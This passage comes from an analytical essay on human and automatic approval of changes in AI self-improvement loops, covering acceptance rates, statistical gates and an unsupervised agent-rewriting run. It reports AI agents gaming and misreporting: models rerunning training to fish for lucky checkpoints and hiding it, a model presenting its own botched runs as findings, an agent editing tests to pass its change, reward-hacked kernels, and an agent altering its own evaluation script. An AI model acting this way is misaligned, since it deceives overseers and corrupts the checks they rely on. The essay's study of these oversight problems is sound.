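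The tests can give different results. Suppose the engineer at the imaginary kernel company reviews 100 kernels in a year and rejects only the one that drops the leftover rows. Her acceptance rate is 99%, but in the copy without her, a faulty kernel goes into every later training run. A colleague rejects 50 of 100 kernels because each nearly duplicates one already in use. His acceptance rate is 50%, but a copy that merged them all would run at about the same speed. Nearly all the evidence consists of acceptance rates because they are easy to collect, while running a second copy takes far more resources.

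### Selection in bits

An acceptance rate is easier to compare with the evaluator's work when both are in bits. If a filter passes a share p of whatever reaches it, the selection it supplies is:

selection = −log₂ p

A filter that passes everything supplies 0 bits, one that passes half supplies 1 bit, and one that passes a quarter supplies 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the share that passes.

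Suppose an evaluator keeps 1 candidate in 1,000, and a person then accepts 9 in 10 of the survivors. The evaluator contributes −log₂(0.001), or about 10 bits of selection, and the person contributes −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Bits from successive filters add up, so the person contributes about 1.5% of the total. To match the evaluator, the person would have to reject 999 of every 1,000 candidates it passed. AlphaEvolve's users are in a similar position, because software selects candidates during a run.

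The comparison with plant breeding used a different quantity, the average information in a yes-or-no decision, which can never exceed 1 bit. By that measure, an approver who accepts 1 proposal in 1,000 supplies only about 0.01 bits per decision, because her answer is almost always no. The quantity −log₂ p, which gives her about 10 bits, is a better measure of how selective a filter is.

The total also depends on where the counting starts. An agent that writes, tests and discards ten drafts before opening a pull request has already done some selecting, which the approver's records don't show.

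### What the bits leave out

An approver who tossed a coin over each proposal would supply 1 bit without using any judgement. Even an approver with sensible rules can filter proposals without improving the results much. In *Admitted Is Not Effective*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026) had one AI agent propose changes to the working rules of a coding pipeline and another, the "notary", judge them. The notary admitted 55 of 89 proposals, which comes to about 0.7 bits, but the pipeline's results on hidden tests did not improve.

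A measure based on shares can also understate the approver's influence, which is the more serious error. It gives every refusal the same weight, whether the rejected change would have caused a disaster or only contained a badly named variable. The engineer who refuses one kernel in 100 supplies only 0.014 bits, but that refusal could matter more than everything the evaluator did that year.

Microsoft's account of ten months with GitHub Copilot's coding agent on .NET, its software development platform, includes a small example of a human veto. An engineer asked the agent to make .NET reject certain odd search patterns that it had been accepting. The agent made the change neatly and edited the existing tests to match, so the tests could not have stopped it. When the engineer read the edited tests, he or she realised that .NET accepted the patterns on purpose, and closed the pull request. In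 the acceptance rate, this counts as one closed pull request among 253.

Refusals can also shape what an AI proposes next. In the same .NET repository, scheduled agents investigate failing tests and try to fix them, while another agent studies how maintainers responded and suggests edits to the agents' written instructions. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which maintainers rejected an attempt to modify a cryptography test. The feedback agent then proposed a rule that would send such cases to the people responsible for that code, and the rule took effect after it passed review and somebody merged it. The refusal thus changed the instructions for every later run, and if the rule works, maintainers will have fewer such attempts to refuse. In the pipeline with the notary, the proposing agent similarly sees the previous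 round's refusals and the reasons for them.

In the extreme case, an AI could learn an approver's standards so well that she never had to refuse a proposal. Her acceptance rate would be 100% and her selection would be 0 bits, even though her standards governed every proposal. The counterfactual test could reveal her influence, but only if the AI working on the copy learned that nobody would refuse its proposals.

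The bits also don't measure any selection people made before a proposal existed. Copilot's agent could not open a pull request in the .NET repository unless a maintainer asked for one. Maintainers merged 41.7% of the May 2025 requests that they have since decided. By early 2026 the merge rate was around 71%, so selection at the approval step had fallen from about 1.3 bits to 0.5. Microsoft attributes the rise in merges to learning which tasks to assign and how to write the instructions, though May 2025 had only 24 requests and better models may have helped too. If Microsoft is right, its engineers lost no control over the work, because they did more of their selecting before the agent started and so had less to reject at approval.

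That defence of a high acceptance rate works only where people choose the goals and write the evaluator. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a project in which agents filed 95% of the issues (tracker entries for work to be done) and wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the project's automatic checks. If people there approved nearly everything, it would be hard to argue that they had already made the important choices.

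### A factory that must ask before changing itself

The most direct measurement of approval in an improvement loop comes from a small study, *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (Zhang, November 2026). It examined a "software factory", a set of scripts, prompts and notes that language models use to turn a written specification into tested code. One operator used the factory in six related repositories over 20 days. One repository held the template for new projects, and the others held products such as a game, a trading tool and a pipeline for writing research papers.

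For each project, a person writes test cases and descriptions of what the software should do, and a script splits the work into tasks. One model writes the code for each task and a second reviews it. The code merges only if all the automatic tests finish without an error, regardless of whether the models report success.

The factory changes in two ways. After a failure, an agent writes a rule giving the symptom, the cause and how to avoid a repeat. When an agent finds a gap in the checks or a recurring manual step, it writes a proposal to change the factory's own scripts or prompts. Agents may write as many proposals as they like, but they may not edit the script that runs the factory, and only a person can approve and apply a proposal.

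Agents made 88 proposals in the five projects that delivered tasks. By the end of the study, the operator had applied 36, left 52 undecided and rejected none. The acceptance rate was 100% among decided proposals, which is 0 bits of selection. It falls to 41%, or about 1.3 bits, if the undecided proposals count as refusals.

Which figure is fairer depends on what happens to the 52 undecided proposals. If the operator applies them all, approval will have delayed the factory's changes but not affected which ones were made. If they lapse, the operator will in effect have turned down more than half of the agents' proposals without explicitly rejecting them. Two projects account for 36 of the undecided proposals, with only 2 of 20 applied in each, while the newest project was three days old, which left the operator little time to decide on its proposals. Zhang concludes that the operator was "approving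 and deferring proposals, not filtering them", which is the most that 20 days of records can support.

The approval step also covered only part of the factory's self-modification. Agents wrote 104 rules, and according to Zhang, each went directly onto its own project's list, which every agent on that project had to read before starting work. The operator later decided which rules were general enough to copy to other projects, which led to 123 copies. Five of the original rules have a note that the same failure happened again, but no copy has a note of it happening again in its new project.

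All five were among the 55 rules that named an automatic check, and none were among the 49 that relied on words alone. Zhang sensibly notes that people may attach checks to the most common failures, so this doesn't show that checks are useless. For example, a check that stops 90% of 50 failures lets five through, while a written warning that stops half of two failures lets one through.

Zhang also tested whether the factory would need less from its operator as it learned, but it needed more. Proposals per delivered task rose from 0.40 in the first project to 1.50 in the last, with one dip. The size of the rise means little, because the last figure is based on nine proposals and six tasks, and one of the later projects involved changing the factory during the work. The backlog is more informative, because over the 20 days agents made proposals more than twice as fast as the operator applied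 them. An approver in that position can let changes wait or start reading them less carefully.

The factory's automatic checks did most of the selecting, and they were faulty. Zhang lists ten defects in the scripts and prompts that decided whether a task had passed, failed or should pause. One script counted a required test as present when its identifier appeared only in a comment. Another could report a pass while defects were still open. The factory's test suite found none of the ten. A second AI agent, brought in to do acceptance testing, found eight, including one introduced by the repair of another. A production run exposed the ninth, and an earlier acceptance test found the tenth. None came to light through the operator's approval of proposed changes to the factory.

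Zhang had no factory without an approval step for comparison, so it remains unknown what would have happened without one. The count of proposals omits other decisions that the operator made, such as approvals at set points within a project. All the data come from one person's work with two model families, and the agents and the operator recorded the repeated failures themselves. There is also a conflict of interest, since Zhang designed the factory and a pipeline that the factory built wrote the paper. Claude drafted the text and the analysis scripts, another model reviewed them, and Zhang approved the claims and decided how to report the negative results. However, the scripts count everything from fixed versions of the repositories, so others with access can repeat the counts. The results are also unflattering enough that bias in the factory's favour seems a minor worry.

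### Acceptance rates on GitHub

Much larger samples exist for ordinary software. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied pull requests that developers produced with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, cover six coding agents from December 2024 to October 2025. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers only closed pull requests in popular repositories. Microsoft combines figures from seven repositories that its .NET team maintains. The most recent figures, for August to October 2026, are on Amplifying's *GitHub Copilot* page, part of a site that tracks coding agents.

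| Source | Pull requests | Share merged | Selection, if people decided every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 567, Claude Code | 83.8% | 0.26 bits |
| Yu and colleagues | 71,677, six agents | 67.6% | 0.57 bits |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 11,048, closed only | 61.3% | 0.71 bits |
| Microsoft | 2,963, Copilot | 68.6% of those decided | 0.54 bits |
| Amplifying | 115,560, Copilot | 68.2% | 0.55 bits |

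Most of these come to roughly half a bit, far more than the approver in the worked example supplies and far less than her evaluator does. Amplifying gives a similar rate of 70.4% for another agent, Devin.

The averages agree partly because of what each happened to include. In the sample of six agents, the share of requests merged ranged from 50.8% for Copilot to 82.9% for OpenAI's Codex, and Codex supplied half of the requests. Without Codex, the overall rate would drop to about 53%. Yu and colleagues also count requests that were still open as unmerged. The same choice determined whether the result for Zhang's factory was 0 or 1.3 bits.

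How much the approver decides also depends on the repository. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, reports that maintainers accepted 37% of fixes from agents new to the repository and 70% from agents that already had 20 or more requests merged there. On these figures, the same agent faces about 1.4 bits of selection in a repository where it is new and 0.5 bits in one where it has that record. This may be because maintainers come to trust an agent they know, or because an agent gets more work where it does well.

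A closed request isn't always a refusal. Of the 253 that Microsoft closed without merging in its main .NET repository, 56 contained no changes. Excluding them raises the repository's merge rate from 67.9% to 73.1%. Microsoft developers had 87.1% of their own requests merged, but they kept the harder, less well-defined work for themselves, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) compares AI agents' and people's requests to change the files that configure servers and networks, using 349,156 requests. It separates agents that a request openly credits from "silent" agents, which leave traces only in the individual commits. Overall, maintainers merged 87.4% of the silent agents' requests and 78.9% of people's. Within the same repository, however, they merged the silent agents' requests 4 percentage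 points less often than people's. For openly credited agents the gap was 8.4 points, even for the same type of change. The study can't show whether approvers are harder on work they know to be an AI's or whether that work is worse.

A merge doesn't prove that anyone read the change. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests had merged within six minutes of opening. Only 39.7% of all agents' pull requests received a review or comment from any account other than the author's. Agents' pull requests were about three times as likely as people's to merge within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. Bots perform some of the merges, and the records don't show which ones.

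Amplifying's figures are hard to reconcile. In its broad count, only 4.2% of Copilot's merged pull requests have a review record, but in a smaller sample, a person other than the author had reviewed 64.2%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people look at the changes. The developer who launched the agent may approve the code by reading and merging it, without leaving a formal review.

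Some approvers also do more than accept or refuse. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, 83.8% of Claude Code requests were merged, but only 54.9% of those went in without further modification. This means that 46% of all submitted requests were merged unchanged, which the acceptance rate alone does not show.

Very little of this concerns AI systems' own code. Two of Microsoft's seven repositories come close, one containing libraries for building AI features into programs and the other helping programs connect AI models to outside tools. Their acceptance rates, 79.7% and 77.3%, were the highest of the seven, possibly because both codebases are newer than most of the others.

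GitHub's tool for running agents on a schedule is a closer case, because agents do much of the work on the tool itself. In one of its workflows, an agent breaks a problem into tasks for coding agents. De Halleux reports in *Meet the Workflows* that 514 of the 761 resulting pull requests (68%) had merged. Another agent looks for weaknesses in how the other agents perform. It raised 29 issues, which led to 14 pull requests, 8 of which merged. One result was an automatic clean-up of abandoned drafts.

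De Halleux doesn't say who merged these changes or how closely anyone read them. GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory* (2026) describes more than 100 such workflows and says that "no one can read all these outputs" except another workflow. The changes improve software that runs AI agents, but they don't alter the models inside those agents.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has published an acceptance rate for changes to the code that trains its models, so the formula can't be applied there. Selection by approvers at either company could be close to 0 bits or well above the half-bit typical of public repositories.

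## Whether approval can tell a real improvement from a false one

Refusing half of an AI's proposals helps only if the refused half is worse than the accepted half. That can be hard to judge even when every proposal comes with a score, because luck affects the score.

Suppose an AI proposes 20 changes to a training method, and none of them makes any difference. The company tests each resulting model on 2,500 questions. The existing model, whose score the company knows precisely, gets half of such questions right. On a test of this size, luck typically moves a score by about 1 percentage point in either direction (the standard error). On average, the best of the 20 models will score about 1.9 points above the existing one. An engineer who sees only that model and its score will probably approve the change, even though the gain came from luck.

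A single useless change would score that well only about 3% of the time, but the best of 20 useless changes would do so nearly half the time. The engineer therefore needs to know how many candidates the AI tried, which the score doesn't show. She could also test the winner on another 2,500 questions. If the winner is useless, its expected gain on the second test is zero, because its earlier luck doesn't carry over. Google DeepMind's researchers saw a smaller drop when AlphaEvolve's best probes gained less on the final tests than during the search.

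An AI can also exploit luck to make a change look like an improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. When the models struggled, both reran nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

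Epoch AI's staff found the reruns by checking the work behind the write-ups and excluded the resulting gains. That left Fable 5 with no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain from a recent human-designed technique, or 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Someone who approved Sol's method from its write-up alone could not have known about the reruns.

### Accepting every higher score

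In an improvement loop, approving a false improvement can do harm beyond that round, because later proposals build on the changed system. Suppose that over 100 rounds an AI proposes 10 changes that each raise the true score by 1 point and 90 that each lower it by 1 point, and that each measured difference has a standard error of 1 point. A rule that accepts any change with a higher measured score will accept 84% of the good proposals and 16% of the bad ones, or about 8 good and 14 bad. All the accepted changes measured as gains, but together they lower the true score by about 6 points.

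If the rule instead requires a measured gain of at least 2 points, it accepts only 16% of the good proposals but almost none of the bad ones. The system still ends up about 1.5 points better.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, call the first rule a greedy gate. They point to a second problem with it, which is that loops often reuse the same test questions. The AI sees how its earlier proposals scored, so its later ones can come to fit those particular questions. Their replacement, called TRUST, requires evidence to build up before it accepts a change. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, one at a time. The evidence starts at 1, and each task multiplies it by:

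1 + η × (Y − u) / u

Y is 1 if the new version succeeds where the old one fails, 0 if the reverse happens, and 0.5 if they tie. The threshold u is the average Y of a new version that is just bad enough to be unacceptable. In the experiments, that version was 10 percentage points worse than the old one, which makes u 0.45, plus a small correction for tasks that earlier rounds may have used. The size of the bet on each task, η, lies between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, a win multiplies the evidence by about 1.6, a tie multiplies it by 1.06, and a loss halves it.

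TRUST accepts the change once the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is that round's share of an overall error budget. The experiments had a budget of 0.30 over 30 rounds. Dividing the budget equally makes α 0.01 in the first round, so the evidence must reach 100. Each acceptance allows a larger α in later rounds, because the rule limits bad changes as a proportion of all accepted changes. A language model can allocate more of the budget to proposals that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if its allocations are poor.

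The guarantee is fairly weak. Under it, up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, could make the system 10 or more points worse. A change that does nothing can also pass, since 86 ties in a row would be enough with the numbers above. And the guarantee assumes the correction for reused questions is large enough, which Gao and colleagues don't know how to determine from data.

TRUST did much better than its guarantee in experiments where AI agents revised their own prompts, memory and working methods for 30 rounds, while the underlying language model stayed the same. The experiments covered six combinations of model and benchmark, with five runs of each. On average, 46% of the changes that the greedy gate accepted were not improvements, compared with 3% for TRUST. The greedy gate made gains quickly but then lost some of them. Its largest fall from an earlier high averaged 5 points, compared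 with 0.05 for TRUST.

The final scores were much closer. The average gain was 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the greedy gate, which finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate accepted many bad changes, but it also accepted 38% to 60% of the real improvements, compared with 11% to 21% for TRUST. Two stricter statistical rules rejected almost everything. One accepted no changes, so its agents never improved, and the other accepted three across all its runs. For a team that can easily undo a bad change, the greedy gate may be good enough. TRUST has a clearer advantage when a bad change would go into an expensive training run.

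Rules like this also need many independent tasks. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested a similar rule on "skills", written instructions that help an agent with a particular kind of task. When the researchers could generate as many tasks as they wanted, the rule accepted the helpful skills after 28 to 52 tasks and stopped the harmful skills and the placebos. On a public set of 87 tasks, failures in the test software left only 29 they could score. The evidence reached 2.25, far short of the required 20, so the rule did not accept any skills.

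### Why no automatic check is perfect

Even unlimited testing would leave some errors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that isn't due to chance. The paper treats an AI agent as a program whose true score depends on everything it would ever do, including after any test has ended. A gate is another program that receives the current agent and a proposed replacement, and must always finish and answer yes or no. Ideally, it would be sound, meaning it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and complete, meaning it never rejects one that is.

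No gate can be both for every possible proposal. To see why, take an agent that fails at some task and build a replacement that contains a copy of the gate. The replacement runs the gate on the proposal to adopt it, then does the opposite of what the answer implies:

- If the gate says yes, the replacement fails at the task, so the gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement.
- If the gate says no, the replacement succeeds, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

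An approval gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate that requires a mathematical proof of each improvement is also sound, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to gates that use random numbers, and to software that only has to find one improvement among the proposals. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to build a replacement that the gate misjudges, but one still exists. They acknowledge that the basic result is close to Rice's theorem, a classic proof that no program can reliably answer most questions about what other programs will do. Their result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out gates that work well on the proposals a company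 actually receives.

The guarantee can be restored if the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and limits the time for generating and testing each one. The gate can then try them all and return one with a higher score whenever there is one. The trick above no longer works, because the replacement would run out of time before it finished running the gate. The script at the imaginary kernel company already works much like this. But the guarantee covers only the score within those limits. A kernel that drops the leftover rows still passes, because none of the 200 test cases has leftover rows.

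Moser and colleagues show that the measured score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks but takes longer than the time limit on all of them, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve one of the others, even with more time. After five rounds, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from ten to five. Every change passed a gate that made no mistakes about the measured score, and nobody was trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

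Moser and colleagues point out that these theorems don't apply to a gate that includes a person, because a person isn't a program guaranteed to finish with an answer. The proof therefore doesn't show that a human approver must fail, but it also gives no reason to think that she will judge well. If she approves whenever the measured score rises, the time-limit problem affects her just as much. If she follows a fixed checklist that a program could carry out, the proof applies to the checklist.

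A human reviewer's main advantage is that she doesn't have to accept the test as given. She can extend the time limit, write a new test or postpone the decision. An AI that had learned her habits might still write changes that appeal to her, but the proof relies on predicting the gate's decisions exactly, and nobody can predict a person that well.

### Fifty-five rules that didn't help

The "notary" carefully judged new rules for a coding pipeline and admitted 55 of 89 proposals, but results on hidden tests didn't improve. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues kept full records, which suggest several reasons.

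The pipeline's agents planned, wrote, reviewed and fixed code for real issues from two Python projects. After every ten pull requests, one agent proposed new working rules based on the reviewer's comments. The notary required each proposal to cite at least two comments, or one comment and an entry from its own log of decisions. It rejected 34 proposals, including eight that cited nonexistent comments, so it was working as intended. The researchers then ran the pipeline on 120 other issues with the original rules and with the final ones. With the original rules, 62 of 240 attempts resolved the issue, compared with 56 with the final rules, a difference that chance could easily explain.

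One problem was that the reviewer made only 0.45 comments per pull request, when the researchers had planned for about six, so there was little to learn from. The notary checked whether the evidence for a rule was real, but not whether the rule worked, and it couldn't tell whether the other agents would follow it. When the researchers planted a rule that required one comment in each changed file, agents followed it in 65% of files. They followed a similar rule for each changed function in only 16% of functions. Most of the admitted rules told agents to "verify" something, which leaves no trace in the code.

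The same small, open model both proposed the rules and judged them, so a stronger or more independent judge might have chosen better. The test could also have missed a modest benefit, because 103 of the 120 issues had the same outcome in all four runs. Still, a person reading the same proposals would have faced much the same difficulty. "Check the interface before editing" is sensible advice, but nobody can tell by reading it whether it will help a particular AI agent.

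Gullstrand Heander and colleagues propose treating each rule as a hypothesis. The notary would admit a rule only if it helped when the pipeline repeated earlier pull requests, and would retire it once the effect faded. But they estimate that detecting a change of 0.2 comments per pull request would take about 225 pairs of runs for each proposal, and the loop produced only ten pull requests between rounds of proposals.

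When a change has a definite right answer, an independent check takes less effort. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own small functions for answering questions. The researchers tested several rules for accepting functions on 138 functions with deliberate faults. Accepting any function that ran without an error let 129 through. Comparing each function with a separately written version and running a further consistency check let none through, and wrongly rejected one of 14 correct functions. An AI judge also let none through, but wrongly rejected two of the correct functions.

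### People and models as judges

If an AI judge is good enough, a company may not need a person to approve changes. Anthropic has some evidence on how AI and human judgment compare, from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

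Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had already made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Picking moments because the researcher's choice turned out badly has the same effect as picking the best of 20 scores. It makes the researcher look worse than usual, just as picking the top score makes a candidate look better. Anthropic says plainly that the first sample isn't a like-for-like comparison. The two results do allow a rough calculation. If the researcher has gone astray in a share w of moments and chosen well in the rest, the model wins more than half the time when:

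0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.5

w > 0.68

So Mythos Preview would do better overall only if Anthropic's researchers went in the wrong direction more than two thirds of the time, which seems unlikely. However, many real moments would fit neither sample, and a Claude model judged other Claude models. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is probably more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

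The results also suggest that a researcher who saw Claude's suggestion at every step, and could recognise when it was better than her own idea, would do better than she or Claude would alone. The experiment doesn't show how often researchers can recognise this. The judge knew how each session had ended, while an approver has to decide before knowing the outcome.

Results from other fields suggest that models' judgement is improving unevenly. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also cite broader work in which models were already better than human experts at choosing experiments.

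A model that judges another model's proposals may prefer its own output, a bias that a person lacks. It would then tend to accept changes like the ones it would have written itself, even if a person had written something better. More capable models may not solve this, since Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it.

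Models can also misread their own results. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the other models' token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs never returned an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the other models could do, but Epoch AI's staff recognised the mistake. Such examples show that people can catch errors a model has missed, but not how often they do, because errors that everyone missed are never reported.

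### How many defects reviewers catch

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant known defects in code and count how many they find. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) did this with AI-written scientific code, using 65 changes with planted defects and 69 without. Automatic checks stopped some defects, and 47 reached an AI reviewer. Eight models, each tested as the reviewer, caught between 31 and 46 of those 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes.

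The developers chose the model that caught 46 but also wrongly rejected 40. If a tenth of all changes were defective, a reviewer with those rates would catch 98 of the 100 bad changes in every 1,000 but also reject about 520 good ones, so only about one rejection in six would be deserved. The true rate of false alarms may be lower, because the GPT models cited inadequate tests in every false rejection, and some of those objections may have been fair. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. For now, a person often has to sort through the rejections.

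Catch rates also depend on what the reviewer needs to know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions and found that AI reviewers' catch rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug. The reviewers did well when the code contained a clue, but badly when spotting the bug required knowledge of the field that nobody had written down. One function used the wrong method to calculate an interest rate between two known points. In all five reviews of that function, the AI objected to something else and declared the code correct.

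Small experiments on reviewers can make noise look like improvement. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared ways of running an AI review and found that two passes through the code caught 22 of 24 planted defects, while one pass caught 14. If the 24 results are treated as independent, a difference this large has a 1.7% probability of arising by chance. But the results came from only eight cases, each run three times. Accounting for the repeats raised the probability to 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold.

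All three experiments tested AI reviewers. The evidence about people mostly consists of defects found after somebody had approved the code, such as the bugs in Anthropic's study of past incidents. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes 163 lines of AI-written code that passed its automatic tests and got a developer's approval before a more structured review found two serious defects. One file can't show how often people miss defects, and incident records leave out defects that people caught and defects that nobody has noticed yet. A company that regularly planted defects among its AI's proposals could measure how often its engineers caught them and how often they rejected sound changes.

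### What a competent approver adds

An experienced approver can interpret a score better than someone who sees it for the first time. Suppose she knows that the real effects of such proposals average zero and typically differ from it by about half a point. If the test has a standard error of 1 point, her best estimate of the real gain is only a fifth of the measured one:

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

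A measured gain of 1.9 points would then suggest a real gain of about 0.4. But software can make the same adjustment if it has the records of earlier proposals. It can also count the attempts, retest the winner and apply a rule like TRUST, probably more consistently than a person would.

Reading the code can't replace these measurements, because no engineer can see a gain of half a point by looking at the change. The company would need about 40,000 questions instead of 2,500 to measure a gain that small with a standard error of a quarter of a point.

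A person adds more when the test itself is wrong, as it was for the .NET engineer who closed the pull request on search patterns and the cell-prediction researcher who noticed the stuck metric. Both knew something about the purpose of the work that the score left out, though neither was better than a computer at measuring improvement. Approvers don't always have this kind of knowledge. None of the ten defects in the software factory's checks came to light when its operator approved changes.

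Human approval is most useful when the approver can also change the test. If the engineer at the kernel company notices the missing code for leftover rows and only rejects that kernel, the AI may later propose another kernel with the same omission to a colleague who misses it. If she also adds matrices of awkward sizes to the 200 test cases, the script will reject kernels with that omission in every later round, even when nobody reads the code.

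## What happens when nobody approves each change

The engineer at the kernel company could stop reading kernels if the script were good enough. Some research teams already let software accept or reject every change in their loops. If human approval is what separates engineering from self-improvement, these loops should differ visibly from loops with human approval, unless people were directing them in some other way.

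### Eight days without an approver

One of the fullest accounts comes from Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a program to improve the program's score until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and software then runs the rewritten agent on a fixed set of tasks and grades it.

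Instead of waiting for a person's approval, the software keeps a rewrite only if its grade is the highest so far. The grade comes from private test data, and the research agent sees only a public score for each task while it works. Every version gets the same budget, so none can get a higher grade by spending more.

In an eight-day autonomous run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the software kept seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers developed over two years, scores 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the software kept two and four rewrites.

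Keeping 7 of 99 proposals is about 3.8 bits of selection, far more than the half-bit typical of approvers on GitHub. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the software rejected had better public scores than the versions they would have replaced. An approver who saw only public scores might well have accepted them.

The rise in the grade is weak evidence by itself, because picking the best of many noisy grades favours versions that scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. Higher scores are better on all four, and the ranges are one standard error.

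| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

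The final agent beat the starting agent on every benchmark, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. Its lead over Weco's production agent is clear in the programming contests and likely in forecasting, where each agent had only three runs. On the other two benchmarks, the difference is within the noise.

The agents also became less likely to produce misleading results. In a separate test, they sped up kernels that the researchers timed in isolation and then inserted into real training programs. The researchers counted a kernel as reward hacking, or gaming the score, if it crashed in the training program or lost more than half of its apparent speedup there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for Weco's production agent. The test covered 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the final agent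 and Weco's differed by about three cases. The count also includes kernels that failed for reasons other than gaming the score.

Most of the changes would look familiar to an engineer. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt and put its whole history into each prompt. The final version divides its effort among five strategies and uses a short summary in place of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks. It also has a rule for avoiding solutions that scored high by luck, but the rule never changed which solution it chose. Srikanth and colleagues say the evolved agents are hard to interpret and may contain parts that do nothing. An approver might have insisted on simpler code without lowering the grade.

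One other change deserved a person's attention. The private scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. Even so, a program under evaluation had altered the evaluation without needing anyone's approval, which is a small step from bounded towards open-ended improvement. The repair may explain part of the rise in the grade, but it can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

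The run without an approver did not clearly produce an agent that was better at improving itself. Weco's production agent wrote all 99 rewrites, and it stayed the same throughout the run. To find out whether the improved agent could do that job better, the researchers ran an "ignition test", which resembles the swap test described earlier. Version 47 and Weco's production agent each made three attempts to improve a copy of version 47, with 50 steps per attempt. The final grade averaged 0.780 for version 47's attempts and 0.782 for the production agent's. Version 47 got close to its final level in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because more runs would have cost too much.

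Before the run started, people chose the tasks and budgets, set aside the private data, fixed the rule for keeping a rewrite, and built both the starting agent and the agent that rewrote it. The language models inside the agents never changed. Under the feedback definition, AIDE² is therefore not yet a demonstrated case of recursive self-improvement, even though nobody approved its changes.

### A forerunner that edited itself

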